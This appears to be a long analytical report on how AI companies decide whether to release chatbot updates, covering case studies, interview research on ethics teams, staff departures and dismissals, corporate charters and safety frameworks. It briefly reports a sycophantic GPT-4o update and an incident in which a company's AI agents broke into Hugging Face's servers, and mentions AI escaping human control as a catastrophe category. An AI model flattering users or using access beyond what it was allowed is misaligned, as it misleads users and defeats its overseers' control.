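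Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but is alarmed that the decision was left to OpenAI. A private company with strong financial reasons to release its best model was judging tests it had run itself, and another company might have gone ahead. Jackson wants governments to assess models before release. The Astra case supports Jackson's concern about incentives better than it supports the proposal for government assessment, because OpenAI did stop, and nobody knows whether a government reviewer would have found the problem sooner.

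OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out safeguards for each stage of a model's life. Researchers keep models in closed test environments. When OpenAI's own staff begin to use a model, the company tests its alignment and monitors it closely. Further protections apply when the public gets access. OpenAI said that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. When a system can cause damage from inside the company, it makes sense to decide on safeguards before staff start using it, and not just before customers do.

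### Comparing the four decisions

| | GPT-4o update | Meta's chatbot rules | Adult mode | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A more likeable default model | Standards for acceptable answers | Erotic chats for adults | A more capable and persistent agent |
| Objectors | Model Behavior team | A senator and journalists; no known insiders | The whole advisory council, some staff and investors | Safety researchers |
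| Their evidence | Long conversations with the model | Reports of sexual role play with teenagers; later, the document itself | Expert judgement and a 12% error rate for minors | Two tests on which it did worse than its predecessor |
| Who decided | OpenAI; no named person | Legal, policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist | OpenAI; Altman announced it | OpenAI; its safety head explained it |
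| What changed the outcome | Users' complaints after launch | Questions from Reuters | Probably several causes, including technical failures and investors | Test results before launch |
| Reform | A promise to block launches over behaviour | Removal of the passages on children | Research before any launch | Stricter requirements from training to release |

The four cases in the table differ in too many ways to show whether objections are more likely to succeed when they include numbers. The testers of GPT-4o had no numbers, and their objections failed. But OpenAI knew about the 12% error rate for some time without cancelling adult mode.

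The public knows about these decisions because employees talked or a company had to explain itself, so they are a biased sample. Suppose staff object to 40 updates and a company releases them all. Thirty turn out to be harmless, and nobody outside the company hears about the objections. Ten do harm, and four of those become scandals. A journalist who investigated the four would find that staff had been right every time, although they had been right about only a quarter of the 40 updates. So a company can't infer from the GPT-4o case how much weight to give its testers' unease in general.

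Sensible decisions can go unnoticed too. If a team drops an update because it fails a sycophancy test, the company usually doesn't announce it, since it hadn't promised the update to anyone. GPT-6.1 Astra became news partly because people were expecting it. Slow harm is also less likely to become a public case than an absurd reply, such as praise for soggy cereal, even if it affects more people. Three of the four decisions come from OpenAI, but it has the most popular chatbot and many current and former employees who talk to reporters, so the count doesn't mean it is more reckless than Google or Anthropic.

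A single case can still disprove a general claim. What OpenAI did in January 2026 shows that a unanimous panel of experts is not always enough to stop a company's plans. Learning how often such things happen would require choosing cases without knowing how they ended. For example, an internal auditor could draw 30 releases at random from the past year, read what staff wrote before each one, and only then look up what happened to users.

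## Interviews and staffing: how much power ethics teams have

The testers who disliked the flattering version of GPT-4o could complain about it but couldn't stop it. Interviews suggest that ethics, responsible AI, and trust and safety staff, whose job is to look for harm in a technology company's products, are usually in the same position. Interviews can also cover some of the ordinary weeks that reconstructions of famous launches leave out.

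### Who decides and who takes the risk

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies. The ethics workers' colleagues usually said they were glad to help, but product managers, who plan what a team builds and when it ships, controlled the time and money needed for a fix. Teams often asked for an ethics review only after training the model, when a serious objection would have delayed the launch.

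Company targets made it harder to object. One interviewee had interned at a company that depended on engagement, where he studied whether to make a product safer by slowing its users down. To win the argument, his team had to prove that the company would lose more money without the change than with it, and he never saw anyone do that. He also had three bosses in three months. Such frequent reorganisations especially hurt ethics workers, because they have little formal authority and rely on knowing the right people.

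Those who objected anyway risked their careers, since promotion depended on launches and growth. One man who had started his company's ethics work left because he expected to have to blow the whistle if something went wrong, and he had no protection. Many interviewees thought the pressure was worst for colleagues from groups that already face discrimination.

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews. Many refused, often because they had signed non-disclosure agreements. This could bias the results either way, since people with a grievance may be more willing to talk, but those who know the most may stay silent because they have more to lose. The researchers also changed the names of interviewees and employers. That probably made people more candid, but it means readers can't tell whether similar complaints come from several companies or from one.

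The researchers also asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies about their employers' ethics teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team. The sample is too small to prove much, but it wasn't made up of people who had come forward to complain.

### What gets through, and what drops out

For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer conducted interviews between February and July 2023 with 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight American companies. They found more formal procedures than Ali and colleagues had. Some companies required product teams to complete an ethics review before release, as they did a security review. Even so, ethics workers had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. At one company with well-defined procedures, an ethics team was told that it had three months before a major launch and that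 "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

Ethics workers got changes made mainly by presenting them as legal compliance, which worked best, or as product quality. One interviewee said that if a single lawyer called something a legal requirement, no executive's displeasure could outweigh it. The product quality argument worked because customers leave a chatbot that makes things up or insults them. A public scandal could also give an ethics team unusual power for a while, and some teams used that power to start longer projects.

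Companies tended to drop concerns that fitted none of these descriptions. One product manager said there was "virtually no way" to make a product fairer if the change made it perform much worse and wasn't legally required. Another interviewee's team worked on helping users understand the company's systems until the company moved the team to compliance work. Small groups of users also lost out, because a fix that helps few people barely changes a company's main figures.

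By this logic, a chatbot company would readily fix invented legal citations, because they annoy customers and invite lawsuits. It would be much slower to act on emotional dependence, since dependent users may be satisfied and keep coming back. Calling ethics "quality" helps only when users themselves think the harm makes the product worse.

Some ethics workers didn't want more power. They saw their job as providing good information, and thought product managers were better placed to weigh it against cost and usefulness. This view is reasonable because someone who looks only for harm may undervalue a product that helps people. But this division of work succeeds only if product managers have a reason to care about the information.

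These interviews can't show how much harm ethics teams prevented. If a team persuades engineers to remove a dangerous feature, nobody can count the injuries that would have followed. Interviewees said this made it hard to defend their budgets. Ahlawat and colleagues suggest measuring how often a company releases an update that failed an ethics metric. That would measure the team's influence, which is easier to measure than the harm it prevented. If 20 updates fail and the company releases 18 of them unchanged, the metric has altered at most two decisions.

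### Decoupling without deceit

Both studies describe decoupling, a gap between an organisation's formal commitments and what it does. Ali and colleagues distinguish two forms. Suppose a company promises to review every chatbot update for emotional dependence. In the first form, staff skip the reviews and so break the policy. In the second, they complete every review but the updates go out unchanged, so the policy achieves nothing. The second form is harder to detect, because an auditor who asks for the reviews will find them all in order.

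Critics often call such commitments "ethics washing", which means inventing or exaggerating a concern for ethics to improve a company's image. Unlike decoupling, ethics washing involves an intention to mislead. The executive who promised the reviews may have meant it, but may also have promised investors a launch in March. A product manager who hears both promises, and whose promotion depends on the launch, will probably put the launch ahead of the reviews.

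The remedy depends on whether the company meant its promise. A company that did may close the gap once somebody points it out, for instance by changing what earns a promotion, but one that did not will need outside pressure. In both cases, outsiders see only that the reviews leave updates unchanged, so the best evidence of intent is probably what executives do after they learn this.

Ali and colleagues mention a survey in which 80% of auditors of AI systems said that clients had failed to carry out some of their recommendations. This does not establish widespread decoupling, because the figure would include an auditor whose clients had ignored one recommendation in a hundred.

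### How product managers see it

Ethics workers describe product managers as the people who decide. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) report in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* that product managers often disagree. The researchers interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people working in product management in several countries. The interviewees saw themselves as upholding standards that senior managers had set. Some assumed that another team had already dealt with ethics. One said he trusted that colleagues had approved a tool before it reached him.

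Engineers think product managers decide, and product managers think their bosses do. Both can be right, because a product manager may have the power to refuse an ethics worker two weeks of an engineer's time but not to move a launch date.

In the survey, 77% said that they or their team lacked clarity about what responsible use of AI looks like, and 37% reported a lack of incentives. One interviewee explained that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff", as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of measurable and unmeasurable tasks would predict. The exact percentages should be treated with some caution, because 27% ticked "none" when asked about challenges. Added to the 77%, that makes 104%, so either some people ticked contradictory boxes or the table contains an error.

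About 80% had taken at least one step towards responsible use. The most common step, taken by 47%, was protecting private data, which a manager can often do alone. Only 25% had audited an AI tool, and 14% had done adversarial testing, in which staff try to make a system misbehave.

Smith and colleagues then compared people whose employers supported such work with people whose employers did not, and report that some practices were up to 14 times more likely with this support. That figure is an odds ratio for adversarial testing at companies with a policy on generative AI, so it compares odds rather than probabilities. If 5% of people at companies without a policy did such testing, their odds would be 5 to 95. Odds 14.44 times as high correspond to about 43% of people, which is between eight and nine times the share.

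The ratio also doesn't prove that writing a policy causes testing. As Smith and colleagues acknowledge, a company that has decided to take AI risks seriously may start writing a policy and testing at the same time.

Clear incentives were associated with six of the eight practices, including audits and adversarial testing. For the other two, protecting privacy and being open about data and models, the association was not statistically significant. Smith and colleagues conclude that individuals can do small things unprompted, while expensive work needs rewards from management. This is plausible, but the statistical contrast is weak, since the two odds ratios that missed significance were both 1.55 and one that reached it was only 1.87.

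Google funded the research, and a large California technology company helped recruit interviewees, with a promise that it wouldn't see the data. A bigger limitation for understanding chatbot companies is that many of those surveyed worked in manufacturing, retail or finance, and some only used AI tools at work. Their answers are therefore better evidence about ordinary companies adopting AI than about the few that build it.

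### Has the position improved?

The studies by Ali and by Ahlawat describe an industry that had just begun to sell chatbots. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) is more recent and reviews 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. Studies from before 2023 mostly describe enthusiasts who tested for bias when they found the time, while later ones describe specialist jobs, compulsory checklists and oversight committees. At some companies, good documentation now counts towards an employee's performance targets.

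Some of this change could come from differences in who took part in each study. One study avoids this problem because the same 26 practitioners gave interviews in both 2020 and 2023. In 2023, they too thought that people treated AI ethics as more important than before.

Although this work is considered important in principle, more than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies put it behind other AI development. This count reflects how often researchers heard the complaint, not how often companies overruled anyone. Two-thirds of the studies relied on interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two ran controlled experiments.

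Researchers inside a company can see more, but their colleagues may be less candid with them. For *Engaged AI Governance* (2026), a company's AI governance officer ran a workshop with eight colleagues. Participation in the research was voluntary, and refusing would not affect anyone's job. But the officer could not promise full anonymity in such a small group, and few people will tell their company's governance officer that they ignore the rules.

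### OpenAI's teams and departures

OpenAI's staffing in 2026 is a different kind of evidence, since the company can't easily hide that a team has closed. Early in the year it disbanded its mission alignment team, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. It had created the team in 2024 to promote its stated mission of ensuring that very capable AI benefits all of humanity. The company moved the seven members to other teams and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist", but he had left by August.

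Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, left in July after less than a year. A person who knew her role told the Financial Times that she was the company's only dedicated ethicist and had no replacement (*OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*). OpenAI replied that ethics "doesn't live with one owner or team" and that several research teams build it into their models.

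Bakalar has not explained her departure. She had recently told a conference that ethics was everyone's responsibility and that an AI developer should never rely on one person as its "moral centre". So she agreed with at least part of OpenAI's defence, but she may still have thought that an AI developer needs ethicists on its staff.

Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, also left that summer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* reports that the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer left at about the same time, as the company prepared to sell shares, so the departures are weak evidence that safety staff in particular were fleeing. One source called the departures an overdue clearing out of leaders who had underperformed. OpenAI filled Heidecke's post, and Saachi Jain held it when the company shelved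 GPT-6.1 Astra in September.

An outsider would need departure rates for the whole company to learn whether safety staff leave unusually often. If ten of 100 safety researchers and 100 of 1,000 other employees leave in a year, the rates are identical, but newspapers will write mostly about the ten. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of very advanced AI remained. That figure is more useful than a list of well-known people who left, but it still needs to be compared with figures for other teams.

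Some people who resign explain why publicly. Jan Leike resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment in 2024 and said that the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Zoë Hitzig also publicly explained her resignation over advertising. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, wrote on leaving that he had seen how hard it was to let "our values govern our actions" (City AM, *Should we be worried that AI’s referees are leaving the pitch?*). These statements are evidence of what three informed people believed, but not of the views of colleagues who stayed or who left silently.

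The work of a closed team may also continue elsewhere in the company. Weeks after OpenAI dismantled a safety team in 2024, Altman announced that he would lead a new safety committee (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*). The mission alignment team's stated purpose was to promote the company's mission, so closing it may not have removed any check on releases.

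### Dismissals in dispute

Dismissals are a more direct test of whether staff can object safely, but the company and the dismissed employee usually disagree about the reason. In February 2026, the radio station KFGO relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan for erotic chats. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex. She called the allegation "absolutely false".

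In the autumn, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Early reports said some sensitive material might have gone to an outside safety organisation, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026). On 9 October, OpenAI said publicly that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It called their conduct a "breach of trust" but did not describe it in detail.

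The researchers give a different account in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report. Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the July incident in which the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

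OpenAI has a legitimate interest in secrecy. Information about a model's weaknesses could help an attacker, and a company that can't trust its staff with secrets may give outside evaluators less access. But outside evaluators are of little use if employees are afraid to answer their questions. The three may have broken a rule, and OpenAI may have enforced it more strictly because their work was inconvenient. To judge that, an outsider would need to see the policy and the messages and know how OpenAI had treated a similar breach by someone promoting a product.

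The researchers also warned that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. This could happen even if OpenAI was right about the breach, because an employee who doesn't know what was allowed may decide to tell METR as little as possible. Clear written rules on what staff may share with an evaluator and a protected channel for objections would make employees less afraid to speak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that one company's framework mentions a policy for raising concerns but guarantees neither anonymity nor freedom from retaliation.

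### A central team or shared responsibility

OpenAI's reply about Bakalar raises the question of whether chatbot companies should have a separate ethics team or spread the work among the people who build the product.

Sharing the work has advantages. Engineers know their own system and can change a design before it becomes hard to alter. A central team may also be too small. One director told Ali and colleagues that small teams couldn't possibly audit all of his company's products. Suppose 40 teams each release one update a week, and each member of a five-person central group can review one. The group will examine an eighth of the updates. If each of the 40 teams instead gives one person half a day a week for reviews, every update gets some attention, and the time adds up to only four full-time jobs.

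But the 40 part-time reviewers all work for managers who want to ship. Each has half a day for problems that may take a specialist a week. None of them sees the other 39 updates, so the chatbot could become slightly more flattering every month without anyone noticing. When a company makes everyone responsible for ethics, each person can assume that someone else has dealt with it, as some product managers did in Smith and colleagues' study.

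A central team can specialise, spot patterns and report to someone whose goals don't depend on the launch, but product teams can ignore it. Some of the ethics workers in *Minimum Viable Ethics* had to persuade product teams to let them examine anything. Working close to a product doesn't guarantee influence either, since OpenAI's Model Behavior team failed to stop the update that made its chatbot flatter users.

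The interviews therefore support dividing the work between product teams and a small central team. Product teams would do the routine checks early and get credit for doing them well. The central team would choose the measures, compare results across products and examine the riskiest updates in depth, with the authority to hold one back. Nobody has tested this arrangement against the alternatives, and a company could still keep it on paper but make it ineffective by giving the central team too few engineers or never letting it use its veto.

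OpenAI says that ethics has no single owner, which could mean that responsibility is shared well or shared badly. The company could show which is true by naming, for a recent update, the person who checked whether it might make users emotionally dependent and the person who could have stopped it.

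## What company charters and safety frameworks commit companies to

The head of a safety team can hold back a chatbot update only if the chief executive allows it. The board of directors can replace the chief executive, and the company's charter, its founding legal document, determines who chooses the board. Charters therefore show who ultimately has the power to stop a release and whether they have duties to anyone besides shareholders.

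### What directors owe, and who can sue them

Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Microsoft are ordinary companies. Their shareholders elect the directors and can sue them for neglecting their duties. Each Microsoft share carries one vote, but the founders of Alphabet and Meta own special shares with ten votes each. These give Larry Page and Sergey Brin together more than half of the votes at Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg alone more than half at Meta. The other shareholders therefore couldn't outvote Zuckerberg if he chose to make Meta's chatbots safer at the expense of profit, or more profitable at the expense of safety.

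Directors of an ordinary company have some legal freedom to give up profit. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, American courts don't second-guess business decisions that directors make with care and without a conflict of interest. A board that rejected the hypothetical $60 million update could argue that it was protecting the company's reputation, and a shareholder who sued would probably lose.

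OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people the company materially affects and a public purpose stated in the charter. Anthropic's purpose is to build and look after advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity is better off in the long run. Both companies are registered in Delaware, where the law doesn't set how much weight each interest gets. A board could reject the $60 million update because of the harm it would do, or give the harm less weight and approve it, and courts would probably defer to either decision.

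Only shareholders can enforce this duty, and only if they own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth. Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November 2026, so the threshold was about 22,500 shares. Directors must include the interests of a teenager who becomes dependent on a chatbot in their balancing, but the teenager can't sue them for getting the balance wrong.

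Many legal scholars doubt that the public benefit corporation can hold directors to account. Some call it nearly redundant, because courts also defer to the boards of ordinary corporations. It may still matter to directors who wrongly believe the law requires them to maximise profit.

### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit with no shareholders. Usually only a non-profit's directors or the state attorney general can sue over a breach of its purpose. When OpenAI needed more money than donors would give, it created for-profit subsidiaries and capped investors' profits at up to 100 times their investment. The cap was so loose that Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, could have made $1.3 trillion before reaching it.

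In October 2025, OpenAI replaced this arrangement and removed the cap on profits. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of a new public benefit corporation that runs the business, and the sole right to appoint and remove the corporation's directors.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, agreed not to oppose the change after obtaining several conditions, which Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, listed in a public statement. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's safety and security committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even when the company's own thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board.

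On paper, this is the stop authority that OpenAI's council on well-being lacked. But the Foundation's board and the company's board consist largely of the same people, so the directors are mostly overseeing themselves. The authority also depends on what counts as safety. If staff treat a warmer personality for ChatGPT as an ordinary product change, the directors can weigh revenue as usual and the committee may never hear about it.

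OpenAI has also changed how it describes its mission. Its tax filing for 2023 gave the aim of building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The filing for 2024 left out "safely" and the phrase about financial return, and gave the aim as ensuring that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. The deletion is weak evidence of a change in priorities, because OpenAI had used the shorter wording since 2018 and a tax form doesn't determine what directors must do. Still, the phrase about financial return would have looked odd in a company that was about to lift its cap on profits.

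### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argued in 2023 that a public benefit corporation lets directors consider the public but gives them little incentive to, since only shareholders can elect, remove and sue them. The trust is meant to change this by electing directors, who would then answer to the trustees as well as to shareholders.

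Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) sets out who now votes on what, and the company's prospectus adds the employees' shares:

| Holder | Voting power | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | None |
| The seven co-founders, through one special share | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors | None from this share |
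| Holders of ordinary shares, including the public | The remaining 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| Employees, through special shares | Certain limited matters | None from these shares |
| Business partners such as Amazon and Google | No general vote | Yes |

*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) traces parts of this design to other companies whose founders kept control. Unlike Zuckerberg, Anthropic's founders can't elect most of the board.

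The trust's majority is less secure than it looks in the table. In October 2026, one of the four board seats it fills was vacant, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by loops, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including the founders Dario and Daniela Amodei. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could break ties. The trust therefore lacked the majority it was entitled to while the company was preparing for its listing.

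The trust's rules are harder to examine because its agreement isn't public. Anthropic's legal advisers have said that the company and some large, long-standing shareholders can sue the trustees. The Harvard chapter points out that this arrangement is flawed because shareholders who might sue trustees for losing them money would be unlikely to sue them for allowing a dangerous but profitable release.

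Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, because the design was an experiment and might need correcting. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The directors it had chosen by October, Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, support that reading, since all three are experienced business executives and none is a safety researcher. Their experience may be enough if their job is to ask safety researchers hard questions.

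Anthropic's trustees wouldn't review a chatbot update. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that they have no authority over daily management or strategy. Anthropic expected them to deal with extreme events, such as the release of a model that could cause a catastrophe. Managers, under a board that the trust partly chose, decide whether the next version of Claude flatters people.

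### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI's old non-profit board used its strongest power on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes the aftermath. Greg Brockman, the company's president, quit the same day. By the next day, investors and employees were pressing the board to take both men back. On 20 November, Microsoft announced that the two would lead a new research laboratory there, and nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees threatened to join them unless the board reinstated them and resigned. By 22 November, Altman was chief executive again. Of the directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept a seat.

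The charter had worked as written, since no shareholder could vote the directors out or overrule them. The directors lost because almost everyone who could build the models was ready to leave, which no charter can prevent, and a rich partner was ready to hire them.

It's harder to say what the employees wanted. Many owned a share in OpenAI's future profits, which gave them a reason to want the company intact. But an employee who cared only about safety might also have signed the employees' letter. The board had accused Altman of a lack of candour, not of releasing something dangerous, and the employees wrote that the directors were incompetent and had undermined the mission. Helen Toner, one of the dismissed directors, later said the board had acted to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission.

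A board that wanted to stop one chatbot update would probably face much less resistance than the board that removed its chief executive in 2023, because a delay of a few weeks doesn't threaten anyone's shares or job in the same way. The 2023 case is therefore better evidence about the limits of a board's power to remove a chief executive than about its power to stop a release. The case may still affect decisions about releases, if later directors learned from it that they can lose their seats for opposing the chief executive.

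### Do these structures drift towards profit?

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales named the tendency of listed companies to lose their social commitments over time "amoral drift". Suppose an investor owns 100 shares in a company that avoids a harmful but profitable product. A bidder who plans to sell the product offers $10 a share above the market price, so the investor would gain $1,000. If the decision were the investor's alone, they would give up $5,000 to prevent the harm. But the chance that 100 shares will decide the outcome might be one in 10,000, so refusing the offer is worth only about 50 cents to them. They sell, and so do thousands of others who would have preferred the company to stay as it was. Directors who expect such a bid may launch the product themselves to deter it.

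Hart and Zingales suggest giving control to a founder or a foundation, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done. At Anthropic, no bidder can buy a majority of the general vote while the founders keep their special share, which prevents the kind of takeover the theory describes.

The Harvard chapter argues that both companies guarded against the wrong people, and predicts that they will still drift towards profit because of "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers with a large interest in the company's profits. AI companies depend unusually heavily on these groups because few people can build the best models and few companies can supply enough computing power. The chapter's main example is Altman's return to OpenAI.

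Anthropic's share sale has since made this pressure more likely. Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC bought a combined $26 billion of shares, and five of the seven already sell chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, directly or through partners. Their shares carry no general vote, but Zinner explains that suppliers' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it fails to pay its rent. Zinner found no evidence that any supplier had used such rights to influence the company, though a supplier could make a manager hesitate over a long delay without having a vote.

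The need for money adds to the pressure. Anthropic kept about $117 billion from its share sale, and about $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the 12 months after September 2026, so it can afford to miss some revenue for a while. But its commitments total roughly $900 billion, so in the longer run it needs either enormous revenue or investors willing to buy more shares. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested before the sale that some investors might pay less for a company with a public purpose. The shares sold at $83, but nobody can know what they would have sold for without that purpose.

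One reply to the argument, from Anthropic, is that public benefit and commercial success usually go together, because a company without revenue can't study the most powerful models or set an example for others. That is true of many decisions, but the trust exists for the ones where the two conflict.

The record of European companies owned by foundations is a stronger reply. Research cited in the Harvard chapter finds that these companies tend to do well financially and that the foundation can help protect a long-term purpose, especially when its directors are separate from the company's managers. OpenAI doesn't fit that condition well because its boards overlap. Anthropic's trust is more separate, but its trustees serve one-year terms, which may be too short for them to become very attached to the role.

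Staff can also lead a company to put less weight on profit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, and that rivals became more interested in the practice when they heard that it attracted recruits. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to help develop ways to slow down automated AI research. Superstakeholders may therefore want caution as well as money, but few have shown that they would quit over a harmful update.

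Fan and Nguyen want to rely less on voluntary designs and legally require every AI start-up's board to have a safety committee. OpenAI has a similar committee, but a legal requirement would also bind companies that would never create one voluntarily. Such a committee would still need a way to learn about ordinary updates.

### What twelve safety frameworks promise

Charters determine who makes decisions at a company, while safety frameworks are supposed to determine when it must hold a model back. Twelve companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. Researchers at SaferAI, a group that studies AI risk management, scored these frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

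Researchers scored companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it didn't mention it, 50% if it covered it moderately well, and 100% if it met the highest standard. A definite commitment ("we will") scored higher than a tentative one ("we may consider"). One researcher gave the first scores for governance and another for everything else, and two more checked them. The overall score is the average of the scores for four areas: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance.

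| Company | Overall | Reducing risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 27% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 28% | 25% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 21% | 20% |

A company that copied the best promise any company has made on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described in detail a senior executive responsible for risk. Companies made firmer commitments to external audits, but the scores don't measure whether the auditors they choose will be competent or independent. Most frameworks let the company decide whether to pause when a model proves dangerous, and don't make clear who has the final say or a veto. Several judge a model's danger relative to what competitors have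 already released. If every company did this, one careless release would lower the standard for all of them.

Small differences between the scores mean little. If all the criteria counted equally, raising OpenAI from 50% to 75% on three of them would put it level with Anthropic. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. More importantly, the scores measure promises rather than conduct, so a careless company can score well by promising a lot, and a careful one that publishes little will score badly. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 without publishing the test results it had promised in its framework. The draft framework had also set specific limits on dangerous abilities, which xAI removed from the final version. Grok 4 had exceeded the draft limits on cyberattacks.

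The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index assesses what companies do as well as what they promise. It covers, for example, their safety research and the test results they publish. It ranks Google DeepMind above Meta, whereas SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead. Both rankings can be right, because Meta's framework contains more specific promises and Google DeepMind has published more safety work. The index's December 2025 edition gave its best grade, a C+, to Anthropic and OpenAI. Both assessments conclude that even the leaders fall well short, and readers can reasonably trust that shared conclusion.

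### Harm that the frameworks leave out

Most of the frameworks cover two to four kinds of catastrophe, such as cyberattacks, help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and AI systems that escape human control. Some companies add harmful manipulation, which is the closest category to the experiments on flattery and persuasion, but the frameworks address harm on a very large scale.

OpenAI and Meta explain how they choose which risks their frameworks cover. A risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. Emotional dependence on a chatbot is plausible, and researchers have begun to measure it. But it builds up over months and many people recover from it, so it would probably fail the last requirement even if it affected millions. That requirement makes sense for deciding which dangers need precautions before anyone has been hurt, but it also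 allows a company to follow its framework fully while its chatbot becomes more flattering with every update.

A framework could help with unfamiliar harm by requiring staff to look for risks that nobody has listed. No company scored above 10% on this. In 2025, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems with a model's personality. That promise therefore matters more to ordinary users than most of OpenAI's framework, but OpenAI made it in a blog post about a failed update.

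The charters of public benefit corporations are broader than the safety frameworks, since the directors' duty plainly covers a lonely user or a child. But the charters don't set measurements or thresholds for that duty, and the frameworks apply theirs only to catastrophes.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. This was probably the best-known commitment in any safety framework. In February 2026, the company removed its unilateral commitments to pause. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that stopping while competitors carried on wouldn't help anyone.

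Amodei gave a fuller version of this argument in November. He thinks halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the technology could do enormous good. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Meanwhile, he wants governments and companies to slow down together, and he proposes legal speed limits that would prevent AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving themselves.

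Economic models of a race partly support this argument, because in them one careful company achieves much less than a rule that binds every company. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023. A promise to pause is useful only if the company keeps it when pausing is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew this one as the cost of keeping it was rising. Companies could also use the argument about competitors to excuse dropping almost any costly safeguard. A company can sometimes hold back alone, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, although that delay was short.

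The retreat drew a public attack in the week of Anthropic's share sale. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The signers accused it of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision and counted over 1,000 signatures within a week. Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus supports the main charge. He describes self-improving AI as Anthropic's core business plan, and notes the company's warning that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't build such AI.

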